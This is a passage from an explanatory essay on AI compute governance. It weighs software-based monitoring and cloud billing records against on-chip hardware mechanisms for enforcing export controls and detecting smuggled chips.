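Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the study by Baker and colleagues, has argued on his website that people should temper their enthusiasm for on-chip mechanisms and that software may often work instead.

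The timetable gives this view some support, because software can be installed on existing machines years before a new chip could be deployed. Regulators may also be able to answer some of their questions from ordinary business records. Ansari cites earlier work by Heim and colleagues that rated monitoring through cloud companies' existing records as "highly feasible". The companies already record chip-hours, types of chip, network layout and power use for billing and fraud detection.

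These records would be more useful than a FLOP meter for enforcing the remote-access rule, because they show how many chips each customer rented. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, partly because a company can falsify its records.

Petrie and Aarne object to relying on software because a program can produce a trustworthy record of the work it handles but can't stop the holder from running something else. They expect software protected by a trusted execution environment to be adequate for some domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide. They doubt that it would hold against a sophisticated holder with unrestricted physical access, and the later TEE.fail attack supports that doubt.

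In a December 2024 paper, CNAS argues that well-designed hardware mechanisms could help detect and deter smuggling and let governments apply export restrictions more precisely. For example, a chip that enforces its own conditions could be exported to a country that would otherwise face a general ban. But Baker and colleagues expect both on-chip and external technical checks to remain open to evasion until research advances substantially.

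Heim's caution is persuasive for a cloud company that wants to stay in business and lets auditors in. Software with a low *v* can be enough for such a company, because being caught would cost it far more than the attack. His caution is much less persuasive for a smuggled chip. No auditor will visit, and the holder can replace any software that isn't locked to the hardware, so only a high *v* inside the chip makes the attack expensive.

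Governments don't have to choose between software and dedicated hardware at the start. Petrie and Aarne expect that software methods for automatically checking AI workloads could later run on dedicated hardware, if it has access to the same information. CNAS argues for starting on the hardware early too, because governments could have the features built into chips and left unused until needed. That would shorten the response to a future crisis by years, but buyers would have to accept chips with a dormant lock, and the dispute over the H20 suggests that many would refuse.
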